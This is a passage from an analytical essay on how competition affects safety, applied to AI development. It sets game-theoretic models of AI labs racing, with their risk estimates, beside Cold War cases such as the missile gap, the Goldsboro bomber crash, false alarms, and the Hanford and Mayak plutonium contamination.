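| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
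|---|---|---|---|
| **Labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Labs race, but each counts all the danger from its own research** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **A common rule binds every lab** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the externality is removed first. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including better odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

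These figures depend heavily on two values that Gan did not measure. Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half of their computing power on capability, which makes the contest as strong as the assumed race requires. The 75% risk at full speed comes from someone else's scenario. If that risk is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause. If it is below about 12%, discounting and the externality alone would lead labs to spend more than half of their computing power on capability. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher estimates a 5 to 10% chance of catastrophe, although those estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff.

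In the model, as in Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, risk rises with the number of competitors. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. Unilateral restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of the one achieved by a rule that binds all three. In models of this kind, rivals may even speed up in response, depending on how large the prize is.

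### Safety research that speeds up the race

Better safety research makes any given pace less dangerous, but it also makes a faster pace more attractive. Gan calculates that if safety research became 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Forcing every lab to spend five times as much on safety would also make them race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule limited their speed as well. Gan therefore expects the race to continue under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that audits safety but doesn't limit speed.

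Making a technology safer can lead people to take more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation, and the added risk can outweigh the safety gained. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the riskiest versions are too dangerous for either state to use, making them somewhat safer may tempt a state to deploy one, which can raise the total danger. Past a certain point, further improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already willing to deploy and added safety changes their behavior less.

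Their model also implies that a large lead doesn't always make a race safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower holds back unless it catches up. But a capable follower that badly wants to win may gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to get ahead. In that case, catching up reduces the danger. This can't happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, because the more capable team always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster.

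### Should rivals know about each other's progress?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are usually safer if they know less about each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits, partly at the rival's expense, but also raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk comes only from developing the technology, so the firms can safely profit from using it once both have stopped.

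A firm wants to continue as long as its profit growth rate exceeds the rate of disaster, which would end those profits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology alone raises profits by 30% per period. When the firms are level, taking business from the rival adds another 50 percentage points. The rate of disaster starts at 20% and grows by a steady 40% per period. If market shares were fixed, the firms would stop when the rate of disaster reached 30%, after about one period. Competition can keep them going until the rate reaches 80%, after about three and a half periods.

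The two firms go no further if each can see what the other does, because a firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues to endanger both. With a long enough delay, it becomes rational for both to race until disaster strikes. In another example, this happens when the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. Fudenberg and Koh also find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that hiding internal capabilities from rivals makes pacing harder to sustain.

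The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, choose a safety level once, and cannot respond to what the others choose. A team that knows the race is close therefore knows how much safety it has to give up. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* already know that they are level, but they might not see a rival's decision to stop. If they do see it, they can respond by stopping too. In principle, rivals would benefit most if they could check that the others have paused without learning exactly how close the race is.

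Information about capability may not be so dangerous either. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth a large sacrifice of safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest in which luck also matters. A state with performance *k*₁ beats a state with performance *k*₂ with probability

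1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The parameter *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning, so the state has little reason to sacrifice much safety for it. If *m* is 50, the same lead gives a 99% chance.

When states in this model learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In other races, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Ignorance can also lead a state to overestimate its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

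Faster detection can make restraint harder when firms don't trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. In a very dangerous example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational enough to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, both firms may stop at the same time. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, neither stops, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, restraint is possible again, because the news travels quickly enough for a firm to risk stopping first.

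Gan argues that publishing research, unlike revealing progress, would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all of the danger that its own research added. Gan concedes that real publication comes with delays, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

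### When precautions help a developer win

All of the pessimistic results above depend on the assumption that safety slows a developer down or uses money it could have spent on getting ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. Suppose instead that it lowers the score by only *k* units, with *k* < 1, because careful work also makes the product better. To win, the follower now needs a safety level below *s* − Δ/*k*, and the same steps as before give the winner a safety level of Δ/(*ke*).

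With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety level is 0.2 when *k* is 1 and 0.4 when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is 0.2, the winner is completely safe, even though precautions still slow it down. If *k* is negative, so that precautions help a team win, even bitter rivals will take them, and competition increases safety. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend steering research toward approaches where skipping precautions gains a team little.

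These models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. If a careless developer stood to lose more than its rivals, through lawsuits or lost customers, it would have more reason to take precautions. On the other hand, the models count only the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then partly a public good, and each side is tempted to leave it to the other.

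The value of *k* probably differs between precautions. Customers soon notice whether a model follows instructions and avoids obvious mistakes, so work on these problems may pay for itself. They are much less likely to notice whether a company has tested for a failure that might happen once in ten years. If so, competition could make AI products more reliable in everyday use while companies neglect the rarest and worst failures.

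## Did the Cold War arms race create dangers that its rivals could have avoided?

The Cold War offers a way to check these models, because the US government has declassified much of what its engineers, generals and intelligence analysts wrote about the risks they were taking. The Soviet record is thinner. Both sides accepted dangers they would have had no reason to accept without an enemy, but some of the best-known incidents resulted more from a holiday deadline or a badly managed computer project than from anything the other side did.

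### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. US intelligence agencies thought the missile program might be running on a "crash" basis, and by early 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting of mass production. Americans began to fear a "missile gap" that would expose them to a surprise attack. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the forecasts that the agencies issued in February 1960 with the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that analysts later established:

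| | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts' main mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the missile it kept testing. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these missiles, which were huge and couldn't stay fueled for long, and to wait for a smaller successor. There were signs of this at the time. A panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but had counted only 15 by late August. One CIA analyst estimated that a large program would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of them. By April 1960 the agencies had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed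 only the test range.

The Air Force replied that American spy planes hadn't yet photographed much of the Soviet Union. The objection was fair, and it became harder to settle when, on 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph some of the suspected sites. But Corona, the first American photographic satellite program, returned usable pictures from August 1960, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's supposedly large missile force barely existed. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department later published. The Air Force dissented and said about 50. The agencies also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach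 of Europe, so it was still a threat even though there was no missile gap.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap was a comparison between the ICBMs the United States had planned and those the Soviet Union was expected to have. The United States could therefore close the gap by planning more missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, although, according to Military Wiki, the CIA director had told him that July that the agencies' estimates differed. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. Kennedy still asked Congress in March for ten more Polaris missile submarines and the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

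Khrushchev had bluffed about a lead in long-range missiles, and the American buildup left him with a real deficit. He had many medium-range missiles, and in 1962 he sent some to Cuba, partly to make up for the deficit. The Soviet Union then built its newer ICBMs in large numbers. By 1972 it had about 1,600, while the United States had stopped at about 1,000, according to an oral history in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*.

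### A launch for the anniversary

The R-16 was the successor the Soviet Union was waiting for, and its designers planned to launch it for the first time in July 1961. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) gives the rocket engineer Boris Chertok's account that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, then decided to launch it by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

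RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from witness accounts and declassified documents. Technicians fueled the missile on 23 October. An electrical fault then burst the seals that kept propellant out of some engine lines, so the missile could stay fueled for only about two days. Nobody had a procedure for draining it. When someone proposed draining it anyway, Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no chance for that in a nuclear war. The next day he sat within 20 meters of the missile while crews ran several tests at once, and the Kremlin called at least twice to ask when the missile would launch.

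That evening, about half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switch that the crew had left in the wrong position after a test. The missile's batteries were already on, so the reset fired the second-stage engine into the full fuel tank below it. The chief designer survived because he had gone for a cigarette. The official count eventually reached 92 dead, including Nedelin, while The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150.

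Investigators blamed the R-16 disaster on a design flaw in the control system and the managers' overconfidence. A team with no rival could have made the same design error. Haste explains why about 250 people were around a fueled missile with live batteries when the flaw appeared. The contest with the United States made the R-16 urgent, but the November deadline had nothing to do with American plans. Nedelin could have cleared the launch pad or waited a few weeks without changing the military balance.

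### Armed bombers in the air

Fear of a surprise attack affected how the United States handled its weapons. In August 1960, the Air Force forecast that by mid-1961 Soviet missiles could damage most of the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force. SAC responded with airborne alert, which kept some armed bombers flying around the clock so that an attack on their bases couldn't destroy them.

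Being ready to attack at once also required a different kind of bomb. With older designs, crews kept the nuclear material separate until they needed it. Newer "sealed-pit" weapons had it built in, so a crash could scatter plutonium or, at worst, set off a nuclear explosion. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the military chiefs called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor". But engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the weapons' safety systems, wrote in 1959 that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". They thought they had to give up some safety to keep the weapons useful.

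On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two four-megaton hydrogen bombs lost a wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. In an attack, the crew would have armed a bomb by pulling out its safety pins with a cord from the cockpit and turning a switch. The aircraft twisted as it broke up, pulling the pins from one bomb. That bomb fell free, its parachute opened, its batteries came on, and it sent the signal to fire when it hit the ground. Only the cockpit-controlled switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's electrical contacts.

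The Sandia engineer Parker Jones concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role" (Los Angeles Times, *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*, 2013). The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, points out that the first bomb's switch worked as its designers intended. But on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes a Sandia film in which engineers say that people or faults had accidentally operated such switches in some 30 other incidents. It was partly luck that this didn't happen at Goldsboro.

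The wing could have failed on any flight, but rivalry explains why the aircraft was carrying two hydrogen bombs that could be set off so easily. The Soviet Union had only about four ICBM launchers at the time, although it could also have attacked with bombers and submarines.

Seven years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 on airborne alert crashed near Thule, Greenland, after a cabin heater set fire to seat cushions. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and spread plutonium over the ice. There was no nuclear explosion, probably because designers were by then trying to ensure that explosives going off at a single point couldn't start one. The fire was an ordinary accident, but the bombs were on board only because of the alert. The Pentagon ended the flights after this crash, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes, and the United States continued to deter the Soviet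 Union without them. By 1968, therefore, the flights were probably an avoidable danger. The case was less clear in 1961, when the United States had far fewer missiles that could survive an attack, whether in silos or on submarines.

### False alarms

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) reported a mass Soviet missile attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account from Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had already taken off, though Carter was not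 on board.

Somebody had fed data from a simulated attack into the live warning computers. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the alarm to a procedural error. NORAD had tested software on the same system that watched for real missiles, and built a separate test site, for $16 million, only afterward. The report traced NORAD's wider computer problems to divided management and an order to use standard military computers that weren't suited to the job. The upgrade was five years late, so haste is a poor explanation. Rivalry made the error dangerous because both sides kept missiles ready to launch, and Brzezinski believed the president would have only three to seven minutes to decide how to respond.

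In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused false alarms that led bomber crews to start their engines. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, that the country had in no way been close to launching a nuclear war. They credited trained officers and a system that checked satellite detections of missile heat against radar. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America. Only four incidents reached the next level of alarm, and none reached the level that would have brought in the president.

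Congress's auditors were less reassured, testifying that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (GAO, 1985). According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same errors could have ended much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The four minor escalations are therefore weak evidence of how the system would have behaved in those more dangerous conditions.

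A Soviet false alarm did come at a tense time, on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet warning satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and ground radars showed no sign of an attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the sensors. As in 1979, the danger came from how little time there was to recognize a technical fault.

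Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike might kill them before they could retaliate. They built Perimeter, a system that would let a few officers in a bunker launch the country's missiles if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost. The nuclear command expert Bruce Blair was uneasy that the system relied on so much automation and so few people. But Perimeter may have made it easier for leaders to wait for confirmation of an attack, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

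### Safer weapons during the race

American nuclear weapons became safer in several ways as the arms race went on, which suggests that rivalry does not always reduce safety. In October 1961, Sandia recommended that nobody have access to a nuclear weapon alone and that weapons have coded controls. These controls became permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Kennedy ordered the locks after the Goldsboro accident and also reduced the Strategic Air Command's alert activity. The locks addressed a different problem from the one at Goldsboro, though. Engineers had developed them to stop unauthorized people from using weapons stationed overseas, according to the National Security Archive's (2022) account of a history by the former Sandia official William Stevens.

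SAC's bombers also got an additional switch, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intent to release a nuclear bomb. After the crashes of the 1960s, a new standard limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in an arsenal of ten thousand or more weapons to one in a million per year. Designers began to use explosives that were harder to set off by accident. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD added checks on outgoing warnings, and SAC told its duty officers that in most situations they should compare NORAD's reports with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

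The arms race gave the military reasons to want some safety measures. Sandia's engineers warned in 1959 that someone might mistake an accident for the start of a war, or that the public reaction to an accident could lead to cuts in the country's nuclear forces. A general who cared only about staying ahead of the Soviet Union would have wanted to prevent both. Safety can therefore help a side compete, as in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which precautions improve a team's chances.

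Many safety improvements came slowly, however. In 1974, Sandia recommended retiring or modifying seven kinds of air-delivered weapons, but officials mostly delayed. Engineers couldn't calculate how likely some weapons were to explode in a fire or crash, and senior officials reasoned that more studies would be enough because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened yet. Concerns about the warhead of a short-range missile lasted until 1990. Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, didn't ban crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime until he came under pressure from Congress and the *Washington Post*.

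The services' most serious objection to safety measures was that a weapon has to work when it's needed. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, wrote in 1959 of balancing safety against "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". For years the Navy kept some of its shipboard weapons with a part removed until a commander decided to fire, but it wouldn't do this with submarine missiles because they would have taken longer to launch. This objection makes sense only if an enemy might strike first.

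Other objections had little to do with the Soviet Union. When Sandia's staff called some safety devices "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that the service had no "goof off" personnel. Defense officials reacted angrily when Sandia showed them weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, because they took it as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile. Cost also mattered. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars to close a loophole that could have let a crew member launch a Polaris missile without permission.

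### Rivalry or domestic politics?

American politics contributed heavily to fears of a missile gap. A US intelligence estimate in August 1960 forecast 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Air Force, whose budget depended on bombers and ICBMs, forecast 700, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the services' short-term interests. Influential senators, including Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, backed the Air Force's criticism of President Eisenhower's defense policy. British analysts, using much the same evidence, forecast the Soviet ICBM force more accurately. But the scare also had causes outside American politics. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) blames the influence of Soviet advances in missiles and space flight on officials and the public, and says that the estimates contributed to the crisis but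 did not cause it.

A well-known remark by Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, suggests that the Soviet Union wasn't reacting to the United States: "When we build they build. When we stop they build." His successor, Caspar Weinberger, quoted it to the Senate in January 1981, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021) also disputes that American restraint would end or prevent an arms race. The opposing view appears in the Congressional Record for 1971, which warns that weapons built against threats that may never emerge "only serve to fuel the arms race"; the missile gap was one such threat.

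Brown's remark is weaker evidence against action and reaction than it seems. In Richardson's equations, a country responds to its rival's total stock of arms, so one with 91 launchers would keep building for years after its rival had stopped at 1,000. This can explain why the Soviet Union caught up, but not why it went on to 1,600. Explaining that requires pressure from the Soviet military and its industry, a wish for superiority, or a reaction to something other than the number of American ICBMs. Brown himself thought American policy made some difference. The Christian Science Monitor's *Brown tells Congress why US needs new arms, and SALT* reports that in January 1980 he asked Congress for a larger budget but also defended SALT II, a treaty to limit both sides' nuclear arms.

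The clearest evidence that rivalry led people to take safety risks they would otherwise have refused comes from American engineers writing at the time. A Sandia review completed in 1987 concluded that, as long as the military needed assembled weapons on alert, nobody could say the country was doing everything possible to keep them safe. Without an enemy, the United States would have had no reason to fly hydrogen bombs over North Carolina. But rivalry only partly explains the rush to launch the R-16, and it doesn't explain the testing of software on a live warning system.

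The two sides responded to each other, but often to threats they had imagined. The United States armed against Soviet missiles that didn't exist, partly because Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in them. Better information corrected the forecasts within about a year but didn't end the larger missile program. By then the program had political support of its own, and intelligence agencies still expected, correctly, that the Soviet force would grow.

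SAC kept bombers on airborne alert more because it feared losing them on the ground than because it feared having fewer missiles. The United States knew by late 1961 that it was far ahead, but a lead in numbers didn't remove that fear, and the flights continued until 1968, when the Soviet Union was catching up. Missiles that could survive an attack did more than that lead to make the flights unnecessary, but it still took a second serious accident to end them.

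## What did rushed industrial expansion cost, and is AI construction repeating it?

Making plutonium for nuclear weapons exposed far more people to radiation than the bomber crashes did. About two-thirds of the American supply came from Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State. The first Soviet supply came from Mayak, in the southern Urals. Each government had its first reactor running about two years after work began, and both sites are still contaminated.

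### Hanford

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that developed the atomic bomb, built Hanford in a race against Germany. Gephart (2010) writes in *A short history of waste management at the Hanford Site* that officials skipped the pilot plants engineers would normally have built first. The contractor informally gave the first reactor a 60% chance of working.

Hanford's reactors turned a little of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium, and chemical plants dissolved the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The most radioactive waste went into underground tanks. The acid would have eaten through carbon steel, and stainless steel was scarce, so operators added large amounts of sodium hydroxide to the waste and stored it in carbon-steel tanks. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hanford Tank Farms* (2024) gives the first tanks' intended life as about 20 years. According to the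 Washington State Department of Ecology's *Tank waste monitoring and closure*, all 177 tanks are now well past their design life, at least 68 have probably leaked, and three are leaking now.

Wartime haste explains how this began but not why it continued. The two wartime chemical plants processed only 8% of the fuel Hanford ever dissolved. The site kept building tanks with a single steel shell until 1964, five years after it confirmed the first leak. Between 1946 and 1958 it also deliberately discharged nearly 500,000 cubic meters of tank waste into the ground, about a quarter of all it produced.

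The most urgent danger to neighbors was iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid. Half of it decays every eight days, so operators could remove most of the danger by waiting. After 90 days, only about one part in 2,400 is left. When pressure to produce plutonium rose, they sometimes waited only 30 to 60 days. From 1944 to 1947, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine (a curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second).

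After the war, the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reviewed the site, and its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949, daily iodine emissions had fallen by a factor of 1,000. No other country had the bomb for most of that time, so the drop fits the idea that a secure lead makes a competitor more careful. But Hanford's staff were also learning how iodine spread and how to filter it. By around 1960, they were letting fuel cool for 200 to 250 days despite intense rivalry with the Soviet Union.

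### The Green Run

After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting the gases they gave off. Emissions from Hanford, a US plutonium site, were too low to practice on, because instruments on aircraft could detect them no more than two miles away. So on the night of 2–3 December, Hanford's staff processed "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the iodine scrubbers off. ACHRE, a US government committee that later investigated radiation experiments, puts the release at roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) gives almost 28,000 curies for all radioactive materials.

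Bad weather kept the plume over the area for several days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level officials would have allowed permanently. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat. ACHRE found little evidence that the experiment had been useful.

The Green Run is a clear case of a risk that the United States took because of competition, since without a rival it would have had no foreign plants to detect. It was a small part of the damage, accounting for about 1% of the iodine that Hanford released in its worst years.

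The health effects are harder to establish. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* attributes higher cancer rates to the release, but ACHRE thought the effects of that one night were quite limited. A federal study of all of Hanford's iodine releases, published in 2002, found no association with thyroid disease, though the researchers said this didn't prove there was no effect. Estimated thyroid doses for children in the most exposed places were high, at 54 to 870 rad, compared with 10 to 150 rad for adults.

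### The bill

According to EPA (2025), the Department of Energy's estimate of the cost to finish cleaning up Hanford rose from $107 billion in 2016 to between $323 billion and $677 billion in 2019. The latest estimate, from April 2025, is between $364 billion and $589.4 billion, with work lasting until 2086. The upper figure three years earlier was $640 billion, according to Cary's *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site*. Exchange Monitor reports that the government has already spent $65 billion on the clean-up.

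Haste explains only part of this cost, because a careful program would also have produced waste and had to pay for its disposal. Legal disputes also add to the cost. GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?*, published in November 2026, describes a disagreement between the department and Washington State that may be costing billions because it has led to more expensive treatment than necessary. Still, removing waste from a leaking tank through a pipe that may be only a foot wide costs far more than storing it properly in the first place.

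### Mayak

Mayak started its first reactor in June 1948 and was making weapons-grade plutonium by August 1949. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) reports that the plant discharged radioactive liquid waste into the Techa, a small river with 41 villages downstream, from 1949 to 1956. About 98% of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951.

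Villagers drank the water and grazed cows on the banks. Officials began to restrict water use and move people away in 1951, but took about ten years to evacuate 7,500 people from the upper river. By then, the average dose in their villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts (mSv). The highest average equals more than 500 years of natural background radiation, which is about 3 mSv a year.

Waste kept out of the river had to be stored elsewhere, including in tanks and in Lake Karachay. In September 1957, a tank overheated and exploded in the Kyshtym accident, releasing about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Nine-tenths of it fell close to the site. The rest formed a trail some 300 kilometers long, and officials evacuated about 10,200 people. In 1967, Lake Karachay partly dried out, and the wind carried radioactive sediment as far as 75 kilometers.

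| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| **Radioactivity released into the river** | 110 million curies, 1944–1971 | 2.75 million curies, 1949–1956 |
| **Doses to people living nearby** | Typically 0.01–0.05 mSv a year from the river at its most contaminated | 35–1,700 mSv on average in evacuated Techa villages |
| **Main health finding** | No detectable link between iodine releases and thyroid disease | About 2% of solid cancer deaths in the Techa villages linked to radiation |

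Hanford put 40 times as much radioactivity into the Columbia River as was released into the Techa, yet the doses were far lower. Most of what Hanford released decayed within hours or days, and the Columbia, a large river, diluted the rest. Strontium and cesium made up about a third of the Techa discharge, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. Some forms of both last for decades, and strontium builds up in bones and teeth. Researchers later used the strontium in residents' teeth to estimate doses, taking about 23,500 measurements, according to *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation*.

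*Solid Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort (1950-2007)* (2013) followed 29,730 people who had lived along the river and linked about 50 of their 2,303 solid cancer deaths to radiation. *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (Preston, 2024) combined riverside residents with people exposed to the 1957 explosion, 47,950 in all. The risk of death from solid cancer rose by about 6% for each 100 milligrays of dose, with a plausible range of 2% to 11%. Some villages received very high doses, but the average was only 37 milligrays, so radiation accounted for a small share of the deaths.

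These figures leave out leukemia and don't cover Mayak's own workers. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that the workers' average external dose was higher than that of Japanese atomic bomb survivors and much higher than that of Hanford's workers. It attributes the high doses to inadequate knowledge of the materials. Ignorance may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fully explain why Mayak put so much waste in a river that people drank from, because Hanford had been storing its most radioactive waste in tanks since 1944. Most of the discharges came in the two years after the first Soviet test, which is consistent with Mayak having expanded production before it had anywhere to put the waste.

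### Targets, secrecy and a producer that regulated itself

Officials at both sites counted plutonium as output, while the harm fell on people downstream and on later taxpayers. A state without a rival might also have neglected this externality, but rivalry made the output more urgent and gave officials a reason to keep the harm secret, so the people affected couldn't object.

In 1946, a Hanford biologist went from farm to farm posing as a government livestock specialist to measure iodine in animals' thyroids without the farmers' knowledge. In 1954, Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia to fishing. The site published no figures on contaminated fish until many years later, partly because the figures could have revealed how much plutonium it was making, but also because of the likely public reaction. The Defense Department objected to a pamphlet about reducing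 contamination, arguing that the Soviets might use the methods to hide their own plants.

Security was sometimes a weak excuse for secrecy. From 1949 to 1952, the army scattered radioactive dust and pellets in the Utah desert to test a possible weapon. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found no document in which officials explicitly argued that revealing the program's general outlines would harm national security. They wrote instead about public anxiety and bad publicity. The chairman of the panel that reviewed the tests' safety was also a strong advocate of the weapon.

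The AEC both produced plutonium and decided how much contamination was acceptable. Its 1947 review shows that a producer can regulate itself well when a hazard is immediate and filters can fix it. The AEC did much worse with waste tanks, whose leaks appeared only years later. Outside regulators got a formal role at Hanford in 1989, two years after the last reactor closed. The Department of Energy still generally regulates the radioactive part of its own waste, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste*.

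The Soviet Union kept Mayak's releases secret until the state was collapsing, and confirmation appeared in the scientific literature only in the early 1990s. American and Russian scientists then studied the affected people together for three decades. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how the United States ended its funding after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

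### Fallout

Open-air nuclear tests spread smaller doses over many more people. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimated that the world's average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 mSv a year, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural background radiation.

Simon, Bouville and Land (2006), in *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks*, estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would eventually cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers among Americans, nearly all in people exposed when young. Most thyroid cancers are treatable. The estimate has a wide 95% range, from 11,300 to 212,000. Such estimates multiply doses by a risk per unit of dose, which varies between studies. An earlier study of people near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, cited in *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in Populations*, found a risk of solid cancer per unit of dose almost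 three times as high as the Techa study did.

After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons. Even if the arms race was unavoidable, they could have prevented much of the fallout by moving the tests sooner.

### Overtaking Britain in steel

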